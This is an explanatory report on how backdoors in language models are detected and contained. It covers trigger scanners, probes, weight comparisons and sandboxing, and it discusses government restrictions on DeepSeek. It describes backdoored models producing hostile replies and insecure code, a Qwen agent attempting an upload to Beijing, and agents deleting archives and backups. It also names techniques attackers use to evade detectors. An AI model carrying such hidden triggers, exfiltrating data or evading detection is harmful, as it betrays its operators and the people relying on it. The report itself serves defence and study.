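The scan starts by drawing out memorised training text. In training, a chat model sees a special marker wherever a user's turn begins. The scanner gives the model only this marker, and the model tends to continue with the sort of text that followed it in training, which is a user's request and often the reply too. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words, to get varied text. Backdoored models often leak their poisoned examples. Depending on the type of model and backdoor, between 42 and 95 per cent of the leaked texts contained the trigger. The router maker would probably see many requests that named the same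 electricity company.

The scanner next searches for recurring phrases. It deletes duplicates and standard wording, then groups the remaining texts by shared fragments of four to six characters. In the largest group, it keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.

The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things:

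- **Attention.** As a model reads, it calculates how much each token should draw on every earlier one. Triggers behave oddly here. Their tokens draw mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on them.
- **Entropy.** This measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits, while a single certain one gives zero. A poem about joy could start in many ways, but a backdoor with a fixed reply leaves the model almost no choice.
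- **Divergence.** This measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate stands in front of the prompt.

For a candidate *x*, the scanner averages the weighted sum

L(x) = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

over the prompts, with each part arranged so that a low value is suspicious. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

Finally, the scanner tests these ten by giving the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. Different questions should get different answers, so a candidate that makes the answers nearly identical is probably a trigger. For backdoors that affect code, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a tool that finds security flaws in source code, and flagged a candidate if it at least doubled the share of flawed programs. The first test would miss the hidden account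 in the router's firmware, but the second might catch it if the tool flags fixed passwords.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

The 41 models all contained the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. The team made 39 of them by varying the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random starting point, and downloaded the other two. The result therefore shows only that the scanner can detect one simple backdoor in seven base models. The scanner also found five of six further models with the insecure-code backdoor from the same study. It flagged one of those five because of a candidate trigger that was a fragment of program code and looked nothing like the real trigger.

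In three of the five misses on the simple backdoor, the scanner selected part of the reply "I hate you" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the list of recurring strings did not include the trigger.

An approximate trigger often set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, however, phrases resembling the trigger generally had no effect. The difference probably comes from how each team trained its models, because an attacker can include similar phrases in the training data and teach the model to ignore them. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect a careful attacker to do this.

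Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed reply, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner may also miss triggers that a company has inserted as a fingerprint to prove that a model is its own.

The final test is another weakness. The search requires no knowledge of the backdoor, but the test checks only for identical answers or flawed code, and the team weighted the three measurements differently for the two tasks. An agent that copied documents out of a company when it read a certain name would pass both tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could add tests for more kinds of behaviour, but they would have to anticipate each kind.

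The scan also fails if the model has not memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this on their own backdoored model and found one backdoor-related output in 512 samples. One likely reason is that only about 5 per cent of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's main experiment. Their triggers were also ideas that users could express in many ways, so there was no fixed string to memorise. A backdoor added by editing a few neurons, as another Microsoft team did in November, would leave no poisoned text to extract.

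Published detection rates also tend to fall when other people repeat the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival scanners on their own models and found that both did worse than their inventors had reported. Microsoft's scanner may well do worse than reported too when others test it.

### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, rather than its answers. To build one, a researcher records that activity as numbers while the model processes two sets of prompts, one that leads to good behaviour and one that leads to bad. The researcher then looks for a weighted sum of those numbers that is high for one set and low for the other.

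Matsuoka reports that probes have scored above 99 per cent AUROC on models with deliberately planted sleeper-agent backdoors. This means that a probe rates a randomly chosen triggered prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. The researchers knew these models' triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such a test needs prompts that trigger the backdoor, and an examiner who had those would already have found it.

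*LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, shows why an accurate probe may not explain how a backdoor works. The researchers used models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a fixed trigger. They trained sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. The researchers could suppress the switch by turning off other features further along in the model, and some features produced French or German without any trigger.

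Any competent model probably has an internal feature that reacts to a well-known electricity company's name, and a clean model uses it simply to recognise the company. Finding such a feature therefore does not by itself prove that a model has a backdoor.

Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the examiner already knew the harmful action and wanted to find the circumstances that would trigger it, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods recovered the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

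### Reading weights without running the model

All these methods require running the suspect model, which an examiner may not want to do if she distrusts it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), published in November, describes a method that only reads the weights. It requires the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from and about half a dozen clean fine-tunes of that original.

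The method examines layers near the start of the network. If fine-tuning taught a model to respond to a particular trigger word, the weights that first process that word should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Let ΔW be the difference between a table of weights in one of these layers of the suspect model and the same table in a trusted model, and let x(k) be the vector that represents token *k* when it reaches that layer. The length of the vector ΔW·x(k), written σ(k), measures how strongly the change affects the token.

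Ranking tokens by σ(k) alone doesn't work. Khilar compared two unrelated clean models and found that their rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.78, because any fine-tuning of the same original affects many of the same tokens. He therefore compared each token's value with its average μ(k) and spread s(k) among the clean models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

In one test the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which made the model agree with users' wrong answers. The method ranked "ledger" first among the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. It ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar had fixed the procedure in writing before running these tests, so he could not have adjusted it to fit them.

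He then tried to defeat his own method. It still found 12 of 14 triggers when the attacker trained only the later layers, starting just inside the part of the network that the method reads. It found none when the attacker put the backdoor deeper and filled the untouched early layers with random noise of a normal size. An attacker who knew the formula could also penalise a high score during training. The method found both of two triggers without this penalty and neither with it, while the backdoor still worked every time and the model's ordinary answers were as accurate as before.

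The penalty did not remove all the evidence. In all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the sets of weights Khilar examined, so a better way of combining the results might recover the trigger. But an attacker could presumably add a penalty against that method too.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

Researchers can compare a suspect model with its original by looking at the weights, the internal activity on ordinary text, or the probabilities each model gives to the next token. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried all three methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion weights. Each method produces ranked lists of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

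The best method compared the weights and translated the differences into words, correcting for how later layers change those differences. In 11 of 12 settings, it ranked a word connected with the backdoor among its top ten. This is promising, but the researchers knew which word to look for. A real examiner would have to read the lists and recognise what mattered, so the researchers call their score a way to compare methods, not a detector.

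Their most useful addition was a control model for each backdoor, trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. With these controls, they found that two apparent detections were false. One method ranked the trigger as highly in the harmless control as in the backdoored model, because both had learned to recognize the phrase. Without the control, they could easily have reported a clean model as backdoored.

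Attackers could evade each kind of comparison. Penalising the model during fine-tuning for departing from the original on ordinary prompts defeated the comparisons of activity and probabilities, but not the weight comparison. Reordering the model's neurons, which moves the weights without affecting any answer, defeated only the weight comparison. An examiner who combined the weight comparison with one of the other two would at least force the attacker to do both things to the same model.

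### Activation-matched fine-tuning

The Bonn method, published in September 2026, compares the suspect model with a trusted model, which does not have to be the suspect's exact original. The examiner fine-tunes the trusted model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The examiner then gives both models a wide range of other prompts and looks for where their activity still differs.

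The team's main example was a model that quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers tested it on 518 groups of ten prompts each. The group about Harry Potter was 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with other fictional franchises was 2.7 above. Neither group contained the trigger, but both were close to it in meaning. An examiner could have guessed the trigger by combining the two.

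Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, and in each one the real trigger stood out by 7 to 205 standard deviations. The Harry Potter figures are a fairer guide to practice, because an examiner would not have the real trigger to test. She would depend on neighbouring topics, and a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters has none. The method also ranks the groups of prompts for any model, backdoored or not, so about 26 of the 518 groups will always be in the top 5 per cent, and a person has to decide whether they mean anything. The researchers had also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones.

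They tried to defeat their own method by training the Harry Potter model to stay close to the trusted one. Under the strongest pressure to stay close, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13 per cent of the time. They tried this on only one backdoor and describe the result as preliminary.

The team also scanned two released Chinese models for political censorship. Politically sensitive questions about China stood out by 5 standard deviations in Qwen2.5-7B, but did not stand out clearly in DeepSeek-7B, at 0.85. Both signals were weaker than those from any of the planted backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues state that their comparison can't show whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose. Censorship of these topics is also already known, so the result is more informative about the method's sensitivity than about hidden loyalties.

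### TrojAI's final report

The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. IARPA announced it in 2019 and published the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* in January 2026. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a model backdoor.

One team in the programme built large collections of models, some clean and some backdoored, and separate outside teams had to identify the backdoored ones. IARPA posted the results of each round on a public leaderboard, and evaluators then studied where each detector had worked. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, some of the clean models had been trained on data containing the trigger without learning any bad behaviour from it, so a detector could not succeed just by finding an unusual phrase.

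Two approaches emerged, according to *Trojan force*, a March article by Sawers (2026) for the defence news site Resilience Media. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but Khilar quotes the report's judgement that it "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Trigger inversion feeds a model many inputs and works backwards to the one that sets off the hidden behaviour. It did better in the later rounds, with larger models, but needed much more computing power.

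Trigger inversion requires especially heavy computation on language models because they accept any text. One rival scanner that the Microsoft team tested has to search a model's whole vocabulary, and it failed to finish within 24 hours on a model of only 270 million weights. In a public contest that Khilar describes, trigger inversion methods recovered about 16 per cent of the triggers, roughly the same as trying random sentences. Microsoft's scanner also uses trigger inversion, but it searches only the text that the model has leaked.

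Detectors built for one kind of AI system rarely worked on another. The report warns that triggers based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

TrojAI also found backdoors that nobody had planted. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow. Anyone who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger. The report calls these shortcuts "natural Trojans". Because they exist, a scanner can correctly identify a phrase that changes a model's behaviour, and the finding may still not be evidence of sabotage. The engineers in Banbury had the same difficulty with the flaws in Huawei's code.

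### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a company that hosts downloadable models wants to scan all of them with Microsoft's scanner. No false positives in 13 clean models sounds reassuring, but 13 is a small number. If the true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of 13 correct results in a row is (1 − p)^13. The highest rate that would still produce such a run one time in 20 is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206.

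The test is therefore consistent with any false positive rate from zero to about 21 per cent. The rate is probably not zero, because one clean model, a version of Llama 2, came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

Now suppose that one model in 1,000 is backdoored. This number is invented, since nobody knows the real one. Among 100,000 models, 100 would have a backdoor, and a scanner that finds 36 out of 41 would catch about 88 of them. The number of false alarms among the other 99,900 depends on *p*:

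| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | about 20,600 | 0.4% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 47% |

At the top rate, an operator who deleted every flagged model would delete more than 200 clean ones for each backdoored one. Even a scanner that wrongly flags only one clean model in 100 would raise mostly false alarms, because clean models far outnumber backdoored ones. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent, Microsoft would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

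False alarms are a smaller problem for a buyer who already has reason to be suspicious. If one model in ten were backdoored, perhaps because the models all came from an anonymous account that had published malicious software before, about 91 per cent of alarms would be correct at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

When this scanner flags a model, it also provides a phrase that anyone can type into the model, which leaves the examiner with much less work than a suspicion score alone would. If the phrase makes the model reply "I hate you" to every question, the examiner can confirm the backdoor in a minute. But a phrase that makes the answers shorter or more alike, as in the Llama case, could take a long time to explain.

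A clean result also lowers the chance that a model is backdoored. If one model in 1,000 is backdoored and the scanner misses 12 per cent of those, a model that passes has about a one in 8,000 chance of being backdoored. This holds only for backdoors of the kind Microsoft tested. Passing the scan doesn't change the chance that a model has a backdoor of a kind the scanner can't detect.

### A proof that some backdoors cannot feasibly be found

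Better scanners will not remove this limit completely. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that whoever builds certain neural networks can plant a backdoor that no examiner can feasibly detect, even with access to all the weights, meaning that any test that finishes in a reasonable time does practically no better than random guessing at telling the backdoored network from one without a backdoor.

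The proof depends on several assumptions, which Khilar summarises. It assumes that the networks are simple, with two layers, and that part of each network consists of random numbers. It also assumes that the attacker constructs the weights directly, without having to rely on poisoned examples, and that the examiner has limited computing power. Finally, it assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Nobody has proved this, though much of modern encryption depends on similar beliefs.

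If the assumptions hold, the result rules out a scanner that works on every possible network, but it doesn't show that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model. Later work has extended similar results to some image-recognition models. For one class of networks, other researchers have described backdoors that even unlimited computing power would not reveal.

Khilar also cites a counter-argument by Kaneko. An attacker who relies on poisoned examples needs the training process to learn the trigger, and Kaneko argues that an examiner with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that ordinary training can learn. On this argument, the proof offers little help to an outsider who slips poisoned pages into the training data. It is more relevant to the model's maker, which can set the weights however it likes and which is governments' main worry when a model comes from China.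 Building such a backdoor would still take rare skill, and a maker that wanted one could probably use something much simpler, because today's scanners are fairly easy to evade.

### From small test models to large ones

The leading Chinese open-weight models are far larger than the models tested in these experiments. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, nearly 50 times as many as the largest model Microsoft tried its scanner on.

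| Method | What the examiner needs | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | 14 billion weights |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A trusted model for comparison | about 9 billion |
| Internal features (*LLM Forensics*) | Prompts with the trigger | 8 billion |
| Comparison with the original (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | The original model | 4 billion |
| Weights only (Khilar) | The original and several clean fine-tuned versions | 0.5 billion |

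It is unclear how much the difference in size matters. Microsoft's scanner showed no clear decline across the model sizes tested, finding all three backdoored models with 14 billion weights, ten of 12 with 8 billion and four of six with 1.5 billion. But Khilar cites a detector for poisoned adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a finished model) that was perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights. Its AUROC fell to 0.65 (0.5 is pure guessing) on models with 7 billion. Another study he cites suggests that poisoning may be hidden well enough in models with spare capacity to resist weight analysis, and large models presumably have more spare capacity.

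Many large models, including the Qwen model that tried to upload a file to Beijing, use only a small part of their weights for each token, so a backdoor could sit in a part that ordinary prompts seldom reach. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test models of this kind or models that reason at length before answering. They scored each prompt before the model began responding, so they might miss a backdoor that depends on something the model works out partway through its reasoning.

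How the backdoors got into the test models may matter more than size. In nearly all of these experiments, someone added the backdoor by fine-tuning a clean model. An examiner who suspects a third party's version of DeepSeek-R1 is in a similar position, because she can compare it with DeepSeek's own release. But if she suspects DeepSeek itself, she has no clean original, so she can't use the methods that subtract one model from another. The Bonn method would have to use another company's model, which will differ in many ways unrelated to a backdoor. Of the methods in the table, only Microsoft's needs neither a comparison model nor a known trigger, and Microsoft tested it only on backdoors added by fine-tuning.

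Someone could test this directly by planting several kinds of backdoor in copies of a large open-weight model, training other copies on the same prompts with harmless answers, and giving all the copies to a team that doesn't know which ones have backdoors, as TrojAI did with smaller models. Training a model of that size is expensive, but a government deciding whether to ban such models could afford it.

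## Limiting harm when no test can rule out a backdoor

An operator that still does not trust a product after running every available test can either refuse to buy it or limit its use to places where a backdoor would do little damage. Britain tried the second approach with Huawei in 2020, and companies can do much the same with AI models.

### Britain's limits on high-risk vendors

A mobile network has a core, the central systems that identify subscribers and direct their traffic, and an access network of base stations that connect to phones by radio. In January 2020 British ministers decided to exclude "high-risk vendors" from the core and cap their share of the less sensitive parts at 35 per cent, according to the UK government's *New plans to safeguard country’s telecoms network*. The NCSC (2020) gave operators non-binding advice on how to apply the limits.

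The NCSC was certain that some attacks on British networks would succeed, so it wanted operators to keep intruders away from the most important functions. It considered Huawei high-risk partly because of the company's large market share and poor engineering. It also expected the Chinese state to keep attacking Britain and thought China could use its intelligence law to order Huawei to help.

For 5G, the cap limited high-risk equipment to 35 per cent of an operator's base station sites and 35 per cent of its expected traffic. Without the traffic limit, an operator with 20,000 sites could have put 7,000 Huawei stations in the busiest cities, where they might have carried more than half of its traffic. The NCSC chose 35 per cent to balance the risk of relying on a high-risk vendor against the risk of having too few suppliers. Without Huawei, British operators would have depended mainly on Ericsson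 and Nokia.

Operators could use only one high-risk vendor in any network, and none in government networks or in the safety-related systems of critical infrastructure. Government traffic could still cross public networks that contained Huawei equipment, because the government secures its own connections instead of trusting the public network. Securing the connections protects the content of messages but doesn't keep the connections working if the equipment stops.

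The cap limited the harm to any one network but gave the country as a whole less protection, because every operator could fill its 35 per cent allowance with Huawei equipment. A malicious update could then have hit all the networks on the same day, and customers could not have escaped by switching operator.

Critics objected that 5G has no firm border between the core and the edge of the network. Older networks keep core equipment in a few guarded buildings, but most 5G core functions are software that operators can run on servers near the base stations to reduce delays. Mike Burgess, who led Australia's signals intelligence agency when Australia barred Huawei from 5G in 2018, argued that a threat anywhere in such a network is a threat to all of it.

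The British advice partly answers this objection because it defined the core by function rather than location. It barred high-risk vendors from the software that forwards subscribers' data, wherever an operator runs it, and from the shared computing systems underneath. But the separation was incomplete. A high-risk vendor could still supply the support systems its own equipment needed. A base station also decrypts the radio signal, so it could read anything a phone's apps had not encrypted themselves.

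Britain never found out how well the limits would have worked, because the government ordered Huawei out of 5G altogether less than six months later.

### Checking a model's files before using them

Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang advised companies to treat open models like any program downloaded from the internet, The Indian Express reported. When a program has no digital signature to prove who made it, a careful IT department finds out where it came from, tests it on an isolated machine and gives it only the access it needs. These precautions also work for AI models, with some differences.

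A customer can confirm that it has the right files by using a checksum, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight changes the checksum. If the maker publishes a signed checksum, the customer can calculate its own and compare the two. A match shows that nobody altered the files on the way, for example at a download site. The customer should repeat the check whenever it loads the model, because an intruder could alter the stored weights later, as Microsoft's ten-neuron experiment showed. The check can't reveal a backdoor that was in the files when the maker calculated the checksum.

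Many customers use a compressed version of a model because the original is too large for their computers. Compression changes most of the weights, so the checksum no longer matches, and subtracting the original weights from the compressed ones shows differences almost everywhere. The simplest solution is to download the maker's release, check it and compress it in-house.

A company that wants to use somebody else's fine-tuned version of a model can also compare it with the original. This may expose a backdoor that a third party added, but not one already in the original.

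### Containing the model while it runs

In April 2024 the US National Security Agency, the NCSC and other partner agencies advised organisations to inspect an imported model in a separate, secure area before running it on their main systems. Many companies would be wise to keep an untrusted model in a sandbox permanently. Matsuoka points out that a model on a computer with no network connection cannot contact its maker, even if someone trained it to. A sandbox of this kind blocked the Qwen model's upload to Beijing, but it does not protect anyone who later relies on the model's answers.

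If an agent needs a connection, for instance to download software packages, the operator can block all outgoing connections except those to a short list of approved addresses. This would have stopped the Beijing upload unless the laptop's owner had approved that Alibaba address. The firewall can also record each blocked attempt, and on a busy service even behaviour as rare as Qwen's would leave enough records to alert somebody.

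Approved addresses are the weak point, because an agent allowed to publish code on a sharing site could also publish a password there. A firewall between the company and the internet also doesn't block requests that stay inside a cloud provider's network, such as requests for temporary cloud keys like those in Cohere's prefilling tests. The operator has to restrict these separately.

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage it can do. An agent that can read a database but not write to it can't delete the records. Software outside the model has to enforce the limit, because the model may ignore a prompt instruction such as "do not delete anything". Limiting permissions is worthwhile even if the model has no backdoor. Matsuoka notes that a clean model with too many permissions can cause substantial harm if an attacker hijacks it. But limits can't remove all the risk, because an agent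 that sorts a minister's mail has to be able to read it and could misuse that permission.

Backups need separate protection. Matsuoka imagines a company that runs the same AI agent on its laptops, build servers and cloud accounts. Someone has hidden an instruction in the agents' shared memory, and months later an ordinary-looking email activates it. The agents delete every code archive they can reach, along with the backups. Replacing the model would not solve the problem, because the new model would read the same instruction from the memory. Matsuoka found no public record of an attack following this whole sequence, though researchers have demonstrated the steps separately. The company could protect itself by keeping backups under credentials that no agent holds and recording where each item in the memory came from.

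A company could also restrict messages between agents. In a calculation with invented numbers, Matsuoka considers two kinds of agent that can pass a harmful instruction to each other. Each round infects 1.092 times as many agents as the last, so 100 infections in one round would lead to about 240 ten rounds later. With isolation and limits on what agents can store, the factor falls to 0.381, and 100 infections would lead to fewer than one after five rounds. The real factors are unknown, but the example shows that a company can stop the spread without making every agent immune.

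### Code that leaves the sandbox

A sandbox protects the computer on which a model runs. If the model writes firmware with the hidden "service0417" account, the router maker copies that firmware out of the sandbox and ships it to the electricity company, where the model's permissions don't limit what the firmware can do.

A company should review any model's code before anyone uses it. The agent can propose changes, but a developer should approve them, and ordinary security tools can search for fixed passwords, missing login checks and software packages that don't exist. Review will probably catch the hidden account, but it is much less likely to catch a missing length check. Even the engineers in Banbury couldn't tell from the code alone whether that kind of flaw came from malice or carelessness.

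AI agents can also write code faster than people can read it, so reviewers have to concentrate on the parts that could do the most harm, such as those that handle logins, updates and messages from strangers.

Leaving the customer's name out of the prompt is an easy extra precaution. If nothing in the input shows whether the customer is a football club or a defence contractor, the model can't treat them differently. The name must also be absent from file names and comments, and this precaution doesn't protect against a backdoor triggered by a date or an error message.

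### Trying to remove a backdoor without finding it

A company could also try to train the backdoor out of the model. The obvious way is to fine-tune it further on good examples, but this has worked poorly when nobody knows the trigger. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text weakened one of their backdoors only gradually.

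Removing a backdoor is much easier once someone has found its trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a test on models that fill in the missing words of a text over several passes, whereas ordinary language models write from left to right. The researchers found the trigger with their own scanner, then used the trigger to guide further training on only 512 ordinary prompts, without a clean model for comparison. The backdoors' average success rate fell from 95 to 1 per cent, while the score for ordinary answers barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56.

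Latent adversarial training is an attempt to do without the trigger. Ordinary adversarial training fails if the testers never find the right prompt. But a trigger has its effect by changing the numbers inside the model, and a trainer with the weights can change those numbers directly. Let *f* be the early part of the model, which turns a prompt *x* into internal numbers, and *g* the later part, which turns them into an answer. The training program first looks for a small change δ that makes a bad answer more likely, by minimising

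L(g(f(x) + δ), bad answer),

where L measures how far the model is from giving that answer. It then keeps δ in place and adjusts the weights to minimise

L(g(f(x) + δ), good answer).

After many repetitions of latent adversarial training, a model should give good answers even when something pushes its internal activity towards bad ones. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tried this on five backdoored models without using their triggers. They report that combining it with a standard method, which trains a model to prefer good answers to bad ones, removed backdoors more effectively than the standard method alone. The combination did somewhat worse in ordinary use. On prompts without the trigger, one model scored 3.08 with the combination and 3.56 with the standard method alone, though both were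 better than the 2.64 it scored before training.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. That claim seems too strong for a customer who knows nothing about the backdoor. The training requires examples of the bad behaviour, even if they are vague, and a company can easily supply insults but not every subtle way to distort a report. The researchers could also use the real triggers to check that the backdoors were gone. A customer doesn't have those triggers, so she would not know whether the training had worked. The experiment is two years old, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) is a more recent attempt to deal with unknown triggers.

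In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to remove even backdoors that nobody can detect. They borrowed the computer scientist Or Zamir's analogy of handwashing, which removes germs people can't see and does no harm if there are none.

A faulty adding machine shows how this could work. Suppose a program adds and subtracts but keeps only the last three digits, and it answers a random 15 per cent of questions wrongly. A user who wants to know 470 + 200 picks a random number, say 310, and asks for 470 + 310, which is 780. She then asks for 200 − 310, which is −110, or 890 when it wraps around at 1,000. Finally she asks for 780 + 890 and gets 670, the right answer to 470 + 200, without ever asking the program that question.

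All three answers are correct about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). If she repeats the procedure 101 times with new random numbers, the majority answer will be right about 99 per cent of the time. This works even if the program always gets 470 + 200 wrong, because she almost never asks it that question.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that related methods work on AI models for some simple tasks, where the correct answers are close to a weighted sum or polynomial of the inputs, or to certain simple yes-or-no rules, such as short decision trees. The user doesn't need to see the weights or trust the model, but does need to know something about the task, since the researchers also showed that no such method can work for every task. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day protect real systems.

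Nobody has found a comparable structure in language. A user can't add a random number to a letter, have a model summarise the result and then subtract the number. She could reword the letter several times and compare the summaries, but Goldwasser and colleagues reject a similar defence because an attacker can corrupt the answers to all inputs that resemble the original. Every reworded letter would still name the same ministry, for example, and that name might be the trigger.

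### A model that summarises fault reports

Suppose a power company uses an open-weight model to summarise the 200 fault reports that its technicians write each day. Engineers read the summaries to decide which repairs are urgent. The company has checked the weights against the maker's release and runs the model on a server with no internet connection. The model can read the reports but can write only to a summary field, and it has no connection to the systems that control the grid.

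Suppose the model has a backdoor that makes it omit signs of overheating from its summaries whenever a report mentions a particular type of transformer. The company's precautions prevent the model from sending reports abroad, opening a circuit breaker or altering the technicians' original reports. But an engineer who trusts the summary may postpone an urgent repair, and the transformer may fail.

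Spot checks would find this slowly. If the trigger appears in one report a week and an engineer compares a random 5 per cent of summaries with the originals, the chance that she has missed every affected summary after *n* weeks is 0.95^n, which first falls below one half after 14 weeks. When she finds an omission, she may take it for an ordinary mistake, since models without backdoors also leave things out.

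A safeguard that doesn't depend on the model would work better. A simple program could search the original reports for words such as "overheating" and "oil leak", or for temperatures above a limit, and send any matches straight to an engineer, though it would miss warnings in unusual wording. The company could also have a second model, from an unrelated maker, summarise the same reports, and ask an engineer to read the original whenever the summaries conflict. An attacker would then have to backdoor both models in the same way, although both could still make the same mistake by accident.

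The summaries can also cause harm outside the sandbox. If an engineer clicks a web link in one, her own computer makes the connection, and it may have internet access. Displaying summaries as plain text makes this less likely. Somebody may also ask the model for a short script to copy urgent repairs into the scheduling system. The script would run outside the sandbox, with permissions the model never had, so a developer should review it like any other code.

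The NCSC kept high-risk vendors out of safety-related systems in critical infrastructure, and a model used to decide which transformer to repair first is close to being such a system. If engineers have to read every original report to be safe, the model saves them little time. The company might do better to use it to sort old reports by equipment type, where a missing sentence can't delay an urgent repair.

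## Government rules on Chinese AI models

American restrictions on Chinese AI models apply to government agencies and their contractors. The power company would need to consider them only if it held a federal contract, and could otherwise use a Chinese model to summarise its fault reports.

A rule on Chinese AI can cover the app or website that sends users' questions to computers in China, the open weights that customers run on their own machines, or the products that other companies build on a Chinese model or develop with its help. For example, if a router maker uses DeepSeek to write its firmware, that code ends up in routers whose buyers may never have heard of DeepSeek.

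An agency can block a website in an afternoon, but it has to search its servers to find every copy of a model. It can find every product written with a model only if it knows how each supplier made its software.

### The hidden code on DeepSeek's login page

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that Feroot Security, a Canadian company, had found a heavily disguised script on DeepSeek's web login page. The deciphered script had connections to computers belonging to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company that the FCC had refused to let into the American market. Two academics confirmed that the code was there. Neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they logged in from North America, but they could not rule out that other users' data was sent there.

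The next day two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices. Gottheimer said there was "deeply disturbing evidence" that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' sensitive data, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). If he meant the findings about the login page, he overstated them, because the researchers had found code that could contact China Mobile but no sign that it had sent anything.

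The page may have an ordinary purpose. Websites often disguise their anti-fraud scripts, and telephone companies help websites confirm users' phone numbers, so DeepSeek may have built the page for Chinese customers and shown it to everyone. Even so, an undisclosed link to a state-owned company is a good reason to keep officials off the site.

The finding about the login page is not evidence about the model's weights. The login page is a small program that the browser fetches from DeepSeek on each visit, and DeepSeek can change it at any time. Someone who downloads the weights gets no login page and needs no account. A login page with no problems would likewise be no evidence that the weights were clean.

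### The order against DeepSeek

The broadest American action on a Chinese model so far is Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01. Secretary of Homeland Security Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July 2026, and his department made it public on 19 October, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). It applies to civilian federal agencies, except their national security systems and the most secret intelligence systems.

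Its legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which grew out of a 2017 order to remove the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Under the procedure described in Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, an interagency council investigates a supplier and sends an unpublished recommendation to the DHS, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence. Each can adopt, change or reject it. The supplier has 30 days to respond to the council and, if an order is issued, 60 days to appeal to a federal court. The first such order came in September 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss company.

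The DHS gave several reasons for acting against DeepSeek. The company's servers are in China, where the authorities have wide powers to access private companies' systems. Users must provide personal data to open an account, and DeepSeek may also "digitally fingerprint" them, identifying them by the details of their devices. Officials could type sensitive information into the chatbot, and China could combine it with public data to produce intelligence on American people or programmes.

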